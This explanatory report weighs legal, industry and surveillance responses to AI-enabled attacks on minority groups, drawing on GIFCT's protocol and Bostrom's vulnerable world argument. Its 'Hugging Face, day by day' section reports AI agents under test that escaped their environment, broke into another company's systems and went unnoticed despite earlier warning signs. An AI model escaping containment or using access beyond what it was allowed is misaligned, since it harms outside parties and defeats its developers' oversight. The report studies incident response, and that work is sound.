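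Intelligence services can watch people abroad and may learn of a plan early. They are often reluctant to share what they know because that could expose a source. A court also may not accept their intelligence as evidence.

AI companies can act fastest. They can suspend an account within minutes under their own terms of service, without asking a judge, and they hold conversations that the police may need. In most cases they decide whether to tell the police, and Canada's Bill C-34 would leave that choice with them. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report certain serious incidents to the state. But it is mainly about models that cause harm or escape their developer's control, so it would probably not cover a customer compiling addresses.

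If a private actor excludes a group without violence, the police may have no crime to investigate. A family refused a home because of biased tenant-screening software would have to go to an equality body, a data protection authority or a court. These can order a company to stop, but they usually act on complaints, and people who never learn why they were refused rarely complain.

### What is binding

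| Instrument | Binding? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council Resolution 1373 | Yes, on all states | In force since 2001 |
| UN Security Council Resolution 1540 | Yes, on all states | In force; its committee's mandate runs to November 2032 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, on its members | In force, without an inspectorate |
| Duty to prevent genocide | Yes, on states | In force |
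| EU AI Act | Yes, on companies that offer AI in the EU | Powers over general-purpose models apply from August 2026 |
| White House accord | No | Six companies signed; first milestones due on 31 December |
| US–China incident channel | Political commitment | Agreed in September; working details not public |
| Congressional hearings | Subpoenas are binding, promises of hearings are not | New Congress meets on 3 January 2027 |

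Resolution 1373 obliges every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven and help other states investigate. The country where the movement is based could not lawfully shelter people it knew were planning an attack. But the resolution doesn't define terrorism, so each government can largely decide for itself whom it covers.

Resolution 1540 covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It defines a non-state actor as any person or entity acting without a state's lawful authority, so it applies to a lone individual or a company as well as an armed group. It would not apply to a plan that used only guns or ordinary drones. Neither resolution mentions AI. The Council's committees review what states report, but they can't enter a laboratory uninvited.

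The Biological Weapons Convention has even less institutional support. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate, but only after someone has allegedly used a biological or chemical weapon.

The Genocide Convention requires states to prevent genocide. The International Court of Justice explained this duty in 2007, when it ruled that Serbia had failed to prevent the massacre of Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica. The duty begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it, and states with more influence over the likely killers must do more. A state does not breach the duty merely by failing to stop the genocide, and it can be held responsible only if genocide takes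 place.

A state's duty to prevent genocide under the Genocide Convention depends partly on its influence over the people likely to commit it. If a movement depended on an American company's AI agents, the United States would have unusual influence over it, even from thousands of miles away. No court has yet applied the duty in this way, and it would not help groups outside the Convention's list, such as women or gay people.

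Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also bans most software that infers a person's race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data such as a face, which makes it one of the few AI laws that address the sorting of people into target groups. But the Commission regulates products and has no police force, and it can't recall open-weight models.

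### The agreements of 2026

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes controls on models in areas including biological and chemical threats, an internal team to check those controls, and outside audits. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that President Trump called the standards "morally binding". At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could stop being morally bound (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026).

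According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies that signed the accord have since agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. None of these steps requires a company to tell anyone about a dangerous user. They could still help indirectly, since an auditor might notice that one engineer can rewrite a chatbot's instructions without anyone else's involvement.

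The channel between the United States and China is for AI incidents that might be mistaken for an attack by the other government. Such mistakes are a real danger with independent actors, who may live in one country, use a model from another and attack a third. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor asking what counts as an incident and who will staff each end of the channel. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, without announcing a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The US Treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this,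 although a duty officer who receives a call needs written instructions.

The US Congress may soon add binding rules. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats' oversight agenda includes how AI companies disclose safety incidents. WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms And AI*, expects questions about how developers test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) show in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that many of the other investigations lawmakers have promised concern Nvidia and its chip sales to China. A congressional committee can force executives to testify, which is useful for learning from a failure but too slow to stop an attack.

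New laws are less certain. In September senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps against harm, and send in government auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). By early December the leading proposals included mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for some companies' systems, but there was no consensus on what a final bill would contain, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Trump opposes rules that might hold the industry back, and the Democrats don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

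### The protocol that followed Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours. Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, then developed a protocol so that each platform would not have to find the next such video on its own.

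The protocol relies on hashes. A hash is a number calculated from an image or video that lets another platform recognise a copy without receiving the original. GIFCT staff watch for attacks and alert members. If the attacker has produced footage or similar material, GIFCT's operating board decides whether to activate the full response. If it does, members share hashes through a common database, and GIFCT informs affected governments. Each platform applies its own rules to the material it finds.

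GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) describes what happened after a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022. The shooting began at about 2:30 p.m. and GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 p.m. This was faster than after the 2019 synagogue attack in Halle, when GIFCT activated it roughly seven hours after the shooting started, according to its *Content Incident Protocol*. Over almost 26 hours, members added hashes for about 740 distinct images and 130 distinct videos from the Buffalo attack.

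The number of hashes shows how many versions people made but, as GIFCT admits, not how many people saw them. GIFCT's database also could not yet handle the gunman's manifesto as a PDF, or links to copies on other sites. This voluntary system left a gap that a regulator had to close. The footage stayed on the video platform BitChute for days, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom refuses to pull the BitChute on its commitment*, and BitChute tripled its moderation team after Ofcom, the British communications regulator, intervened.

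GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 56 activations between the Christchurch attack and 2 October 2026, 21 of them in 2026. The recent rise doesn't necessarily mean more attacks, because GIFCT widened its categories in September 2025. It now also issues advisories about confusing events and responds when an attacker had a large online presence but made no video. GIFCT has sometimes been slow to report what it had done. After a shooting in Memphis in September 2022, it didn't add its summary until December, and GIFCT (2022) acknowledged the delay.

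The protocol shows that competing companies can cooperate within hours if they have agreed in advance what sets off a response, whom to call and what to share. But its task is unusually simple, because the attack has already happened and every company can recognise the same video. GIFCT responded to the attacks in Pirkkala, Delhi and Tumbler Ridge, where the perpetrators had used ChatGPT beforehand, only after the violence had begun. A private conversation about a possible attack has no hash that would let another company recognise the same plan.

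### Hugging Face, day by day

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered this. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Although the breach was an accident, it shows how long two skilled technology companies needed to trace and explain an attack by AI agents.

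| Date in 2026 | Days since the attack began | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | 0 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 20 July | 9 | OpenAI realises that its own agents did it |
| 21 July | 10 | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 27 July | 16 | Hugging Face publishes a detailed reconstruction |
| 30 July | 19 | Hugging Face corrects its account of third parties |
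| 26 August | 46 | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports |
| 30 September | 81 | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing |

Hugging Face contained the attack before anyone knew who was behind it. It did so two days after detecting the intrusion, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Responders therefore don't always have to know who the attacker is before they act. The model's help also slightly supports the argument for open weights.

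Attribution took longer and depended partly on luck. According to OpenAI's dates, set out in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel stolen credentials it had found in an internal investigation. OpenAI connected the two incidents only when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. A hostile actor would not have contacted the victim, so nine days may be an optimistic estimate for a deliberate attack. During the Rwandan genocide, an average of at least 5,000 people were murdered each day, or at least 45,000 in nine days.

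There had been earlier chances to act. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the agents' behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

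OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review was valuable, but only OpenAI's own report covered the weeks of missed warnings. A company under investigation should not choose which dates investigators can examine.

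### From report to review

For the movement with the list of addresses, a complete response would have seven steps.

| Step | Who could do it today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The AI company, to police in its own country | An international desk that accepts such reports from companies |
| Verify | Police, with the company's records and the minority's own organisations | Quick access to evidence held abroad |
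| Attribute | Police, intelligence services and security firms | A neutral body with this task |
| Decide | Each company and government for itself | Anyone who can direct companies in several countries at once |
| Contain | Companies close accounts, banks freeze money, police make arrests | Any way to recall an open-weight model |
| Protect the target group | The state where the group lives | A force ready to step in if that state won't |
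| Review | Courts, legislatures and public inquiries | A standing investigator for AI incidents |

Countries could close the reporting gap at little expense if each named an office whose staff take calls at any hour and know which foreign office to contact. The US–China channel connects two governments, and the American cybersecurity agency's planned information-sharing centre for AI would deal with threats to infrastructure. Neither is meant to take a report from a company that has found a list of families who might be targeted.

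If there is time, the company should save its records and call the police before it closes the accounts, because a sudden ban alerts the movement. If members seem about to leave for the minority's villages, the company should close the accounts at once and report afterwards.

Mistakes about who is behind a threat can hurt people who have nothing to do with it. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, false online claims that he was an asylum seeker helped to fuel riots across the country, according to Newswav's *Tech firms must act to stop spread of illegal content*. Even careful technical investigators make mistakes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face had to clarify that the maintainers of ExploitGym, a testing project, had taken no part in the incident. Responders can often block an account or guard a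 building without naming a culprit, and they should name one publicly only when they have good evidence.

Decisions are hardest when several parties must agree. A company can suspend its own service, but not a rival's. The Security Council could oblige every state to act, but any permanent member could veto this. For a few urgent cases, governments and companies could agree in advance what would trigger a joint response, as GIFCT's members have done for videos of attacks.

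Protection is the step most likely to fail. Since 2015, American intelligence agencies have had a formal duty to warn intended victims, including foreigners, when they have credible and specific information about an impending killing or kidnapping. They may instead warn whoever is responsible for protecting the victims, which helps only if the recipient acts on the warning. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia about a possible attack on public gatherings in Moscow. President Putin dismissed such warnings as blackmail, and days later Islamic State gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall. A government that despised the targeted minority might do even less. Neighbouring states could then open their borders, put pressure on the government or ask the Security Council for troops, but such help reached the Yazidis and the Tutsi late or not at all.

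The United States has an independent board that investigates every civil aviation accident, but no equivalent body to review AI incidents. Lau and colleagues report that a new cross-party caucus in the House of Representatives intends to assess the causes when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. A caucus is an informal group of members and has no power to demand documents.

### Bostrom's case for stronger powers

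In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether it would be better to give somebody the power to fill all these gaps. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be luck, since we can't put a ball back.

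He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States have too little capacity for preventive policing to reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone opposes. Global governance is too weak to solve the most serious coordination problems between states. People's motives vary widely enough that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

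Bostrom describes several kinds of vulnerability. He calls the one closest to the threat from independent actors "easy nukes". He imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could make a nuclear explosion from common materials. Some of the many people able to do this would do it, and cities would not survive for long. Other kinds come from powerful states that gain by striking first, or from millions of people who each do a little damage.

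He considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance. He expects the first two to be limited at best. Suppose 1,000 people would use an easily made weapon, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year. At least one success is then almost certain (99.996%). If education and mental health care halved the number of such people, the chance would still be 99.3%. It would fall below 10% only if ten or fewer were left. (These numbers are invented, but they show why Bostrom thinks a partial improvement in motives would not be enough.)

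Preventive policing would have to be just as thorough. To show what it might involve, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI would monitor the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost less than 1% of the world's annual output. Global governance would also be necessary because protection from such a weapon is a weakest-link good, meaning that one country that failed to police its residents could leave everyone exposed.

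Bostrom says that a vulnerable world would give us a reason to strengthen policing and governance, but that other reasons might outweigh it. He adds that stronger policing and stronger governance could both lead to disaster through tyranny. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or recommend building the panopticon now. Even a system built in advance and left switched off would risk "turnkey totalitarianism".

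### Objections

Bostrom's argument doesn't easily apply to an attack on one people. He counts an event as civilisational devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people. Destroying a people of half a million would be an enormous crime, but it would fall far below that threshold. Someone who accepts permanent surveillance of everybody to save civilisation need not accept it to prevent smaller attacks, especially if guards, DNA screening and ordinary police work could prevent many of them.

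The evidence also doesn't show that AI is a black ball. In the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models, few novices completed the central tasks with or without AI. Better models may change this, and Bostrom would say we should prepare before they do. That is a good reason to write emergency plans and guard the few steps every attacker must take, but a weak reason to put the whole world's population under surveillance.

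If such a system had the same 0.1% error rate as the imagined chatbot detector, it would wrongly accuse about eight million people. People similar to those suspected in the past would probably be wrongly accused more often, because both software and officers learn from past suspicions.

After 2001 the New York Police Department sent plainclothes officers to map Muslim neighbourhoods, cafés and mosques. The commander responsible testified in 2012 that their reports had produced no leads for terrorism investigations since he took over in 2006. The surveillance made many Muslims afraid to pray, talk about politics or join student groups.

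In Xinjiang, in western China, the government has gone much further, turning a system for preventing attacks into a means of persecuting a group. Human Rights Watch examined a police app there in 2019 and found that the system flagged people for investigation for such things as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours. The authorities detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, saying they were fighting terrorism and extremism. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

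Nobody can guarantee who will control a permanent surveillance system in 20 years, even if defenders of strong policing are right that these are abuses and that a better government would use it better. Whoever took it over would have a record of where every member of every minority lives, whom they meet and what they say at home. A private persecutor might find it easier to bribe one official with access than to build anything himself.

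Global governance has a similar drawback. A single world authority that turned against a group would leave its members nowhere to flee. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that competition between states is an important check on tyranny, because people can see how others live and sometimes escape to join them. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, also object to letting a small, unrepresentative group of experts make choices about catastrophic risks for everyone.

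If a few people can use AI to do the work of thousands, governments have more reason to stop rogue actors early. But officials could use the same systems to replace the police officers and clerks who might refuse an unlawful order. Leaving the task to AI companies would not avoid the problem, since a company that monitors everyone's conversations and can cut people off from essential software also has a great deal of power. It seems safer to have one group detect threats and another judge them, without letting the second group order a response alone. This division slows the response, but the Hugging Face case suggests that the delay is tolerable when the victim can contain an attack without waiting for anyone's permission.

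### Limits on the responders

Courts can check emergency action without always delaying it. In the United States, the attorney general can authorise urgent national security surveillance at once but must apply to a special court within seven days. A company or police force that suspended someone's access to AI could face the same rule, with access restored automatically if no judge approved the suspension in time.

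Without such a rule, mistakes can last for years. In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and the EU froze his assets. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that this had violated his rights, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a proper chance to answer it. The UN removed his name in 2012. By then the Security Council had created an independent ombudsperson to review requests for removal from its al-Qaeda list, but most other UN sanctions lists still don't have one.

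Reuters reports that the Senate talks on AI also considered letting a developer challenge the decision in federal court if the government blocked the release of a model it considered unsafe. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders. A community that feared the model would need its own way to challenge a decision not to block it, and Reuters doesn't mention one.

Time limits make governments justify a power again after the panic has passed, but legislators can renew the power out of habit. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it repeatedly, and the National Security Agency used it to secretly collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. In 2014, an independent oversight board with access to classified files reported that it had found no case in which the programme had made a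 concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the country. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. A time limit is therefore more useful when an independent body has to report on results before each renewal.

Reviewers also need to choose their own questions. They should be able to see the alarms that came to nothing as well as the attacks, and publish what they find without the permission of the agency or company involved. Krishnan reports that at the Senate hearing in September, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents and how well safeguards work.

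The threatened group should have a say because it suffers most of the harm when responders do too little or too much. Before the Christchurch attack, the Islamic Women's Council of New Zealand repeatedly told officials about growing hostility to Muslims, but the state was paying more attention to Muslims as possible suspects than as possible victims. A royal commission reported in 2020 that the security agencies had concentrated inappropriately on Islamist terrorism, although it did not find that this was why they missed the attacker.

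*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticises the nine private forums on AI that the US Senate held in 2023, because technology executives had extraordinary access while the public could not hear what they said. Hickok and Rotenberg want public hearings, and had asked the Senate to include people directly affected by badly designed AI systems.

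Some evidence, such as where a community's guards stand or which informant exposed a plot, is too sensitive for an open hearing. A few representatives of the community could see such evidence in confidence, advise on how to protect people and require a review if officials ignored a warning. Choosing them would be difficult, since religious leaders may not speak for the women, dissidents or secular members of their community. Officials would also have to keep the representatives' names and contact details off any list that an attacker could obtain.
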